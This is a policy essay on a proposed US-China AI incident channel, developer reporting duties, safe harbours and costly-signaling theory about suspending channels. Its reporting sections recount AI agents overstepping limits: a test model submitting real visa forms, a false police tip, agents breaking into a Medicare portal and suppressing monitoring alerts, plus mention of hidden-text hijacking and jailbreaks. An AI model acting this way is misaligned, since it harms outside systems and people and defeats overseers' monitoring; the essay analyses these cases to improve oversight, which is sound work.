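Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi said that their countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made by SI, and that SI should not run major military operations autonomously. Such an agreement would extend the Lima understanding well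 beyond nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on Bessent's account. Xi's published remarks include only the general principle of human control.

On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Three days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Neither government seems to have announced by 4 December that it had, but a week of silence is weak evidence of a cancellation. China's defence ministry, for example, waited ten days to discuss a meeting on military crisis communication that it held with the Pentagon earlier in November.

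It is also unclear whether the channel works in any form. Officials may have a rudimentary channel that they haven't announced, for example if they have exchanged phone numbers. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. No specific plans for AI at that meeting seem to be public, and an agreement among all the members is unlikely because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two presidents could still name contacts for the channel there, which would take very little time.

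### What would happen in a real incident

Neither government has said publicly who will answer calls on the channel, which events warrant an alert or how the recipient should respond, as EconoTimes noted in November. The official statements also don't set a time limit for replying or require developers to tell their governments anything. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would help prevent incidents, but a channel also depends on developers reporting the incidents that happen anyway, and American reporting rules are still a patchwork.

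Suppose an American company's AI agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network in early December. He Lifeng's staff could phone the Treasury, since the two offices have been negotiating for months. But the Treasury does not supervise AI developers, so its officials would have to find someone at an agency that does. That person would then have to find the right engineer at a company that might not yet know about the intrusion. An American official trying to reach Beijing might find it even harder to choose whom to call. China's delegation in Geneva included people from the science, industry and planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and Beijing has not said which of them, if any, would now answer a call.

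Without an agreed reply time, the Chinese ministry would also find a delay hard to interpret. Six hours of silence might mean trouble, or only that American officials were still making inquiries.

The September agreement would still help somewhat. Both presidents have said publicly that their governments should tell each other about AI incidents, so an official who calls about one is carrying out agreed policy and needn't fear looking weak or disloyal. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent also know each other, and their relationship may be the closest thing the two countries have to a working channel.

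### The military working group

The two militaries have a separate and better established arrangement, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the officers discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed, strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation. When the presidents agreed to set up the AI channel in September, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communication (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

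The working group meets on a schedule, so it is not a hotline, but it brings together officials who may later have to deal with each other in an emergency. Cancelling its meetings would be one of the quieter ways to suspend military channels. A different group handles encounters between ships and aircraft at sea. It met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for these encounters.

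Neither side has published anything suggesting that these meetings covered AI. An AI incident could still begin in a military network, for instance if a company's agents got into a logistics system that a navy uses. The admiral who discovered this would naturally call the officers he already knows on the other side, but the developer would have the facts, and its government contacts are civilians. Washington and Beijing could avoid holding two contradictory conversations by agreeing that whichever office receives such a call, military or civilian, must tell the other at once.

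### Hopes and doubts

Analysts in both countries make much the same case for the channel, and it does not depend on trust. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that the other side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. In *China US launch AI dialogue* (aisafetychina), one Chinese expert calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects such as joint exercises, agreed terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis.

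Most doubters expect the channel to achieve little, but few call it harmful. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects distrust to be an obstacle and would start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says the problem is that the two governments have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

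Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, has a related doubt about what Washington wants from the arrangement. Cui thinks the United States is looking for a model in which the two countries manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Trump more or less confirmed this on 20 November, when he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins" and that restrictions on advanced chips would stay.

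The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. China's foreign ministry called them an "important pathway" in the global governance of AI, which it wants centred on the United Nations (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This disagreement is serious for the dialogue, where each side can spend a whole meeting on its own vision, but it matters much less for the channel. An official who needs to know whose agents are in a ministry's network doesn't first have to agree with the other side about the United Nations. The governments therefore have a good reason to finish the channel without waiting for the dialogue to produce anything else.

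### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department published interim rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with them.

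China had reason to think the United States was not honouring their 2025 trade truce. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* explains that the United States was to hold off on new technology curbs while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials complain in turn that China is sending too few rare earths. The truce runs until 10 January 2027.

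So far Beijing does not seem to have retaliated by refusing to talk. Xi pledged more cooperation on AI three days after the rule appeared, the naval talks in Shanghai went ahead, and on 23 and 24 November the two sides held their first talks on farm trade under a new Board of Trade (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). If UDN is right, they also confirmed a date for the AI dialogue after the rule appeared. This is mildly encouraging, but China was hosting a summit that week and had little wish to disrupt it. January will be a better test if the truce expires without a replacement.

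China also has stronger means of retaliation than refusing to finish a channel that may not yet work. Halting mineral exports would hurt American manufacturers within months, while the refusal would do the United States no measurable harm. But refusing would not immediately harm China either, and China suspended other talks over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. Its officials could also stall without announcing anything, by taking a few extra months to name a contact or approve a draft, and Washington could not easily tell this from ordinary bureaucratic delay.

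Politics in Washington is a further risk. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and one analyst said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver on his promises. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." That is a weak basis for a channel that should still work after he leaves office. A change of president has already ended one such arrangement, the Geneva talks.

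The chip rule could also weaken the channel without anyone suspending it, by giving developers a reason to hide incidents. If a Chinese company rented American chips in a Malaysian data centre in breach of the rule, and its AI agents got into a hospital's network, an honest report would include where the agents ran. That might lead the Commerce Department to the chips, so the company would want to keep quiet, and Beijing might not press it to report the incident. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, but American officials would find this hard to defend in Congress, and Beijing would have to believe that the Commerce Department would keep the promise.

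## Channels between governments and AI developers

The US government can't warn China about an incident that an American developer hasn't reported, and so far developers have often reported late. In May 2026, for example, a model that the American developer Anthropic was testing sent an unwanted visa application to the US State Department. Anthropic didn't tell the department until October. If the application had gone to China's foreign ministry instead, the US government could not have warned China for more than four months, however good the channel between the two governments was.

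### Two late reports

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later. The news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

A legal deadline would have shortened only the 29 days in the middle. In the two months before that, the company's monitoring failed, so it didn't know there was anything to report. The last delay happened inside the Australian government, which apparently had no arrangement for passing urgent reports from developers to the people who needed them.

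*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in the visa case, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It sent 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report on several such incidents the next day.

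The harm was negligible, but the model had done something a test environment is meant to prevent. An official who noticed a batch of half-finished applications from a data centre might reasonably have suspected that someone was probing the site. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, repair their systems and prevent a repetition (MeriTalk, 2026).

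Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. As in the Medicare case, most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference to the police.

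### What Washington asks for

In mid-September no American federal rule clearly covered cases like these. A company listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A model that submits the wrong form does not obviously trigger either kind of rule.

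President Donald Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. He put Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, in charge (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the Force declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The following week, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

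None of this probably created a legal duty. A task force of advisers normally can't create one by issuing a statement, because that requires a statute or a regulation made under one. MeriTalk also reports that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting on 17 October, eight days after declaring it mandatory. Developers may well comply anyway, because some of the officials who made the demand can investigate them, and all of those officials will help decide future rules.

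The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also asked Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to design a reporting process for developers. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Four weeks later, Michael described progress but had not presented a finished process.

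On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity, published the most detailed federal text, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer's summary, a *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or keep people in charge of it. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *near-miss* is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

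The agencies want developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The agencies also provide ways to share information with them about incidents and near-misses. The visa applications look like a control incident under this definition, and the Medicare breach probably was one too.

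An event is not a control incident if its primary cause was an outsider's instructions, such as text hidden on a web page to hijack any agent that reads it. This exclusion will be hard to apply quickly, because a developer may not know for days whether that happened. Since the Force also wants to hear about hacks and jailbreaks, Michael's process should say that companies can report an event first and classify it later.

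### The November meeting

The Force met again on 12 November and discussed how to make reporting less risky. Officials have given two accounts of what it wanted. In one, reported by Bloomberg and relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, an unnamed official said agencies should limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. The official said the standards agencies use in regulatory action over such incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information.

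*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA) reports that a government spokesperson linked the legal relief to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. By the spokesperson's account, a power company could report an attack by an AI agent without fear of legal consequences, but the agent's developer would not get the same protection.

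The administration does not seem to have published the recommendation, so developers can't check which account is right. Even in the more generous account, the Force only advised agencies, so a developer's lawyer would be unwise to rely on the recommendation before an agency adopts it in writing.

### What the law requires elsewhere

California, New York and the European Union have set reporting duties for AI developers. These duties differ most in how quickly a developer must report and how large the penalty is for failing to.

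| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
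| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly the same kinds of incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
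| Australia | No duty specific to AI developers seems to be in force | None | None | None |

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, although the California Legislature's analysis of the bill counts from the incident itself. In the Philadelphia case, if the deadline had run from the incident, the report would have been due in July or August, before Anthropic knew about the incident. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives a developer with poor monitoring more time.

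The European code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories should file a first report within 2 days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

Neither the visa applications nor the Medicare breach clearly meets the definition in California's SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the law covers deception by a model only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the Medicare portal had been European, the breach might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under European rules, in which case OpenAI's email would have been at least 24 days late.

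The fines in the table differ greatly for a large company. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% of turnover is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. That maximum may be less than the developer spends on deciding whether it has to report.

Australian law puts the duty to report cyberattacks mainly on victims. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious attacks on their systems within 12 hours, but a developer whose agent breaks into a system has no matching duty. The government set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach but doesn't seem to have published a draft reporting duty for developers.

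None of these deadlines suits a crisis channel between states. A government that has promised to message a rival within an hour of suspecting a problem could wait two weeks for a report under California's law, and that report would go to state officials. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the state's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the federal government, the governor, the Legislature and state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list doesn't include foreign governments, so a warning to China would have to go through the federal government.

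Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will also report to the Legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly report can show which failures recur, but it is too slow to help in an emergency.

### When a developer gains by reporting

Suppose a developer has discovered an incident that nobody else knows about. If it cares only about its own costs, it will report the incident when

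cost of reporting < probability of detection × penalty for concealment.

The harm to a developer from reporting an incident includes lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The penalty for concealment includes everything the developer would suffer if outsiders found the incident first. The figures below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Probability of detection | Penalty for concealment | Expected cost of concealment | Choice |
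|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Conceal |
| With a safe harbour | 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Report |
| With better detection | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | Report |
| With a larger penalty | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Report |

With the starting values, the developer conceals because reporting costs it 10 and the expected penalty for concealment is only 6. Either halving the cost of reporting or doubling the chance of detection is enough to change its decision. Doubling the penalty has the same effect in the table, but a government has to prove concealment before it can punish it, and a company can often say that it was still establishing the facts.

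On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, giving developers another reason to worry that what they disclose could be used against them. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. His evidence includes OpenAI's own report in October that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

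A lawyer at another developer could conclude from the suit that OpenAI should have published less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency that he says hides the true extent of its violations. The suit therefore makes concealment legally riskier too, and it is too early to know whether developers will publish more or less as a result.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it will also be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Ferguson's FTC can also pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses. A developer should therefore expect that what it reports to the Force will reach officials who can punish it.

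Outsiders have already discovered some incidents that developers had not disclosed, so the chance of detection is well above zero. The possibility that employees will leak raises it further. If 22 people at a company know about an incident and each has an independent 1% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is about 20%. With 50 people, it is about 40%, enough to make the developer in the table report. The chances aren't actually independent, because colleagues talk and one leak may encourage another. But protecting employees who speak out is probably an easy way to improve reporting, and SB 53 also provides for reports from employees.

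The table leaves out a third option, which is not to look for incidents. A developer that never discovers an incident can't conceal it, so it may face a smaller penalty if outsiders find it. If that penalty is 15, the expected cost of not looking is 0.2 × 15 = 3, which is less than the 5 for reporting with a safe harbour. The safe harbour then encourages a developer to report the incidents it knows about without encouraging it to look for more. To correct this, a government would have to raise the penalty for carelessly failing to detect incidents above 25, lower the cost of reporting below 3, or require monitoring directly. Monitoring deserves at least as much attention as deadlines, since inadequate monitoring caused the longest delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases.

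Some developers report more than this calculation predicts. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa forms. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developer's instructions or goals, and disclosed six more incidents with it (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The companies may want to keep a reputation for candour with officials they will deal with again, or may think outsiders would have found out. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they have not disclosed, so the published ones are weak evidence of how often developers report.

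### What a safe harbour can promise

One kind of safe harbour stops an agency from using what a company tells it as evidence, but the agency can still investigate and punish the company with evidence from elsewhere. The other kind stops or reduces the punishment itself. The 12-month limit on liability described by the official cited by Bloomberg sounds closer to the second kind, though it isn't clear how far it would go.

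Australia has a law of the first kind, the Cyber Security Act 2024, which restricts how the government may use information that a victim of a serious cyberattack volunteers to the national coordinator. But the drafters were thinking of companies that had been hacked, and the Act probably does not cover a developer whose own agent did the hacking.

The American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, has the same weakness. It protects companies that exchange information about digital threats with each other and the government. It would probably protect a developer that shared the address of a criminal's server, but it's much less clear that it would protect one that admitted its own agents had broken in somewhere. CNA also notes that the law is due to expire in December.

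Federal agencies can promise not to act on a report, but they can't normally bind a state's attorney general or a private plaintiff. California sued OpenAI four days after the Force had discussed leniency. With a promise from agencies alone, the developer in the table might therefore still lose 8 or 9 by reporting, instead of 10, and would still conceal. Congress could give stronger protection by passing a law that overrides state claims, but the states would object.

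### Whether leniency makes developers careless

The main objection to safe harbours is that companies have less reason to prevent accidents if they can escape the consequences by reporting them.

The objection has merit, but the effect may be smaller than it first appears. In the table, the safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting from 10 to 5. Without it, however, the developer would have concealed the incident at an expected cost of 6, so the expected cost of having an incident falls only from 6 to 5. A precaution that costs 5.5 and is certain to prevent one incident would be worth buying without the safe harbour but not with it. The effect is much larger for a developer honest enough to report anyway, because its cost falls from 10 to 5.

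Better detection avoids this trade-off. If the chance of detection doubles, the developer reports and pays 10 for each incident instead of 6, so it has more reason to prevent them. But somebody has to pay for inspectors or independent researchers and give them access to the developer's systems.

Defenders of leniency usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration then invited pilots to report such close calls, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the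 reports. It removes the names before sharing what it has learned.

In return, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension for breaking a rule if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received about two million reports, so pilots and other aviation workers evidently trust the system. Its effect on accidents is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The system shows that a government can be lenient about honest mistakes while keeping the power to punish recklessness.

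The aviation reporting system would need changes to work for AI. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of leading developers, and most readers could guess whose model had filled in visa forms. Pilots also have a reason to be careful even without a regulator, because they may die in a crash, while a developer's managers face no comparable risk. The system also excludes accidents, which would probably rule out events as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The aviation model therefore supports leniency for near-misses and small control incidents much better than for incidents that two governments would need to discuss urgently. For those urgent incidents, a government could protect only the developer's first message, so that the developer loses nothing by warning early but remains accountable for what its agents did.

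The choice of recipient is easier to copy. NIST writes standards and doesn't regulate developers, so it could take NASA's role and pass on only what others need to act. Michael's office in the Defense Department is a less natural choice, because the department buys AI systems and a company might hesitate to describe its failures to a customer. But a defence office is better placed than NIST to receive a warning at night and get it to someone who can act. A good process might send emergencies to an office that can respond quickly and near-misses to NIST.

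### Warnings from the government to developers

A notification duty requires the developer to report to the government, but often doesn't require the government to reply. On a crisis channel, the government can also warn the developer, ask it questions and tell it what others have seen.

Governments often have information that is useful to AI developers. Intelligence services may learn that a foreign group is trying to steal a model's weights, or another developer may have found a flaw in widely used software. A government may also need information from developers, for example when a foreign ministry calls to ask whose AI agents are in its network. An official who knows which engineer to call at each developer may have an answer within the hour. If the government can only receive reports, the official has to wait for a company to notice the problem.

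*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House said it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about software vulnerabilities. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes voluntary reporting under a federal initiative called Gold Eagle, which depends on the liability protections of a 2015 law. Such exchanges help companies fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but they are less suited to asking a developer at short notice whether it has lost track of an agent.

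Warnings from the government can also make reporting more attractive. Suppose they are worth 5 to the developer in the table, and only developers that report their own incidents receive them. The net loss from reporting falls from 10 to 5, as it does with a safe harbour, but the government hasn't forgiven anything. It would be wrong to withhold urgent warnings, since that could hurt people who had no part in the concealment. But the government could reserve extras for developers that report, such as regular briefings on how other developers' controls have failed.

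Officials have reasons to hold back information from developers. A warning may reveal how an intelligence service obtained its information, and a developer may employ few people with security clearances. A company might also profit from knowing about a competitor's troubles. In most cases the government can avoid these problems by sending only what the developer needs, such as a server address and a time.

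Frequent contact might also make officials reluctant to punish a company they depend on for information. Clayton has said both that people want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that its dialogue with companies should be candid. One office will find it hard to police companies and talk candidly with them, which is another reason to separate the people who exchange warnings from those who bring cases.

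In the visa case, the State Department had one odd application in May, which it had little reason to notice, and 19 more by August. If a clerk had passed them to an official who could ask each large developer whether its models were filling in visa forms, Anthropic might have discovered the problem weeks before October.

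## What suspending a channel signals and what it costs

Once two governments rely on a crisis channel, either can pressure the other by refusing to use it. Suppose governments A and B have a channel for AI incidents, and B adopts a trade rule that A badly wants withdrawn. A announces that it will take no calls on the channel until B withdraws the rule. A has now put pressure on B without moving troops or imposing tariffs, and it can reverse the decision with a single order.

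The argument for suspending a channel in protest at a broken rule is that a government can say the rule matters to it whether or not it does. Suspension is more persuasive because the government also loses the protection the channel gives it. A government that cared only a little about the rule would not accept that loss, so the other side should take its objection more seriously.

A therefore hopes that suspension will work as a costly signal of its resolve. That depends on how much A loses by suspending the channel, when the losses occur, and how easily B can see them.

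### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. Leaders who *sink costs* spend money at the start, for example by mobilizing troops, and can't recover it whatever happens next. Leaders who *tie their hands* suffer only if they later back down, for example because voters will punish them for abandoning a public threat. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon is puzzled that the logic ruling out bluffing does not seem to operate in every real case.

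Suspension fits neither description well. A sinks almost no cost on the day it closes the line. Its losses come while the line stays closed, and backing down ends them. Backing down harms A only if it has publicly vowed to hold out.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes a closer match, *installment costs*, which the sender incurs over time. Its main example is an American nuclear base in a country that the United States wants to show it will defend. Building the base is a sunk cost. The installments are the cost of running it and the continuing risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon. For a government that suspends a crisis channel, the installments are almost entirely risk of this kind. The match isn't perfect, because the government's installments end as soon as the other side gives in, whereas Quek's don't depend on the other side's response.

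Quek points out that the sender may stop incurring some installment costs, which weakens the signal. For example, A can announce a three-month suspension but answer the phone after three days. He suggests that the sender may need to reinforce such a signal by tying its hands. A's leader could swear on television not to reopen the line until B withdraws the rule. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also make the line harder to reopen in an emergency.

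Quek also tested how people judge such signals. He gave 1,707 American adults a story about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and varied the kind and size of the cost of sending the threat. When the cost came in installments, a high cost made the threat more credible than a threat that cost nothing, but a low cost did not. This suggests that a suspension that costs A little would not make its signal more credible. But Quek told his participants exactly what the signal cost, whereas B would have to guess what the suspension costs A.

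Suspension also differs from the best-known military signals. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands: mobilizing an army costs money, and it makes the government more likely to win, so fighting becomes more attractive to it. Closing a crisis channel doesn't make A stronger, and at most it shows that A will accept some danger over the rule.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

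*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) contains the theory that best explains how suspension could work. Schelling asks how a government can use the danger of a war that would ruin it too. A threat to start such a war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, but a threat to raise the risk of one is easier to believe because the government doesn't have to choose disaster. Schelling sums up this second threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

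He compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person rocks the boat so that it really might tip over, the threat is more convincing.

Suspension resembles this in three ways. Neither government controls whether an incident happens while the line is closed, both would suffer if one escalated, and B can remove the danger by giving A what it wants. Schelling also notes that a threat meant to make someone act, rather than keep him from acting, is often a punishment that continues until he complies. A's refusal to take calls until B withdraws the rule is such a punishment.

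But A can end the risk whenever it likes by reopening the phone line, so B may simply wait for A to lose its nerve. Schelling calls such a contest a war of nerves and notes that starting a risk one can stop doesn't guarantee a win. His ideal device for such threats, by contrast, is a box with a roulette wheel inside that might set off a war on any day, and that nobody can switch off until the other side complies. Closing the line still removes one advantage B had, which was being able to keep its rule by doing nothing.

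The danger is also hard for A to control, because A can't know whether the next three months will bring no incidents or four. The danger probably grows during a dispute, because officials on both sides are more likely to see an accident as an attack. If A estimates the danger of suspension from its experience in calm years, its estimate will probably be too low.

Schelling describes another reason to cut communication. A husband and wife are arguing by phone about where to meet for dinner, and she wins by naming the place and hanging up. He would rather eat with her at the wrong restaurant than eat alone, and he can no longer argue. A government might hope to win the same way, by stating its demand and refusing to listen to objections. This would work poorly on an AI incident channel, because engineers and duty officers use it to exchange server addresses and warnings. B could still argue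 about the trade rule through its embassy, and A would mainly lose messages it wanted to receive.

### Three months without the line

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each month there is a 2% chance of an incident for which the two governments need the channel. If the channel is closed at that moment, the chance that the incident ends in disaster is 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. A disaster, such as an armed clash over a misread accident, costs each side 1,000. Suspension therefore has an expected monthly cost to each side of

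0.02 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 2,

and three months of it cost each side 6. Schelling treats risk in a similar way. He compares a 1% risk of an enormous disaster each week with a steady weekly loss of 1% of that disaster.

B doesn't know whether A values the withdrawal of the trade rule at 12 or at 4. Suppose A expects B to give in after three months of suspension but not before. If A values the withdrawal at 12, it gains 12 − 6 = 6 by suspending the channel. If A values it at 4, it would lose 2 by suspending, so it leaves the channel open. B can therefore conclude from a suspension that A values the withdrawal at 12, which makes the suspension a costly signal.

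The reasoning depends on B holding out. If A expected B to give in after one month, A would lose only 2 by suspending the channel, and would do so even if the withdrawal were worth only 4, so B would learn nothing from the suspension. For the signal to be informative, A must expect B to wait longer than two months, even if B decides much earlier that A is serious, and both governments remain in danger during the wait.

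B also loses 6, so the suspension leaves the two governments worse off by 12 in total, not counting the harm the disaster would do to any third country. A could instead cancel an order for B's aircraft and lose 6 because it has to buy worse ones elsewhere. A would cancel the order if the withdrawal were worth 12 to it but not if it were worth 4, so B would learn exactly as much as it would from the suspension. B would lose some profit, but the risk of war would not increase.

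The cancelled order would also be a better signal because B can estimate fairly well what A loses by buying worse aircraft. To estimate what A loses by suspending the channel, B has to guess how likely A thinks an incident is, how much A thinks the channel would help, and how bad A thinks a disaster would be. If B believes A puts the monthly chance of an incident at only 0.5%, it will put A's loss over three months at 1.5. A government that valued the withdrawal at 4 would readily accept that loss.

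Suspending a channel can apply pressure as well as convey information. Suppose B would lose 5 by withdrawing the rule and 6 by refusing, because it expects a refusal to keep the channel closed for another three months. B then gives in, whatever it believes about A's resolve. Its decision may later look like proof that the signal worked, although B gave in only to end a danger that A created.

### Cheap and uninformative, or informative and dangerous

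As the example illustrates, any government that wants to show resolve by suspending a channel faces a dilemma. If the two sides hardly need the channel, suspending it carries little risk and the rival learns little. If they do need it, the rival may learn something, but only because both sides are in greater danger. Only the chance of an incident varies in the table.

| Monthly chance of an incident that needs the channel | Cost to each side of three months' suspension | Would A suspend if it valued the withdrawal at 4? | At 12? | What B learns from a suspension |
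|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 1% | 3 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 2% | 6 | No | Yes | A values the withdrawal at 12 |
| 5% | 15 | No | No | A would not suspend, so the question doesn't arise |

A three-month suspension is informative only if the monthly chance of an incident is between about 1.3% and 4%. A could suspend a rarely needed channel for longer, but this wouldn't avoid the dilemma. To show that it values the withdrawal at more than 4, A must accept an expected loss of more than 4. Since A would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the suspension must raise the chance of one by more than 0.4 percentage points, however long it lasts. If incidents were as rare as in the first row, the suspension would have to last more than 40 months.

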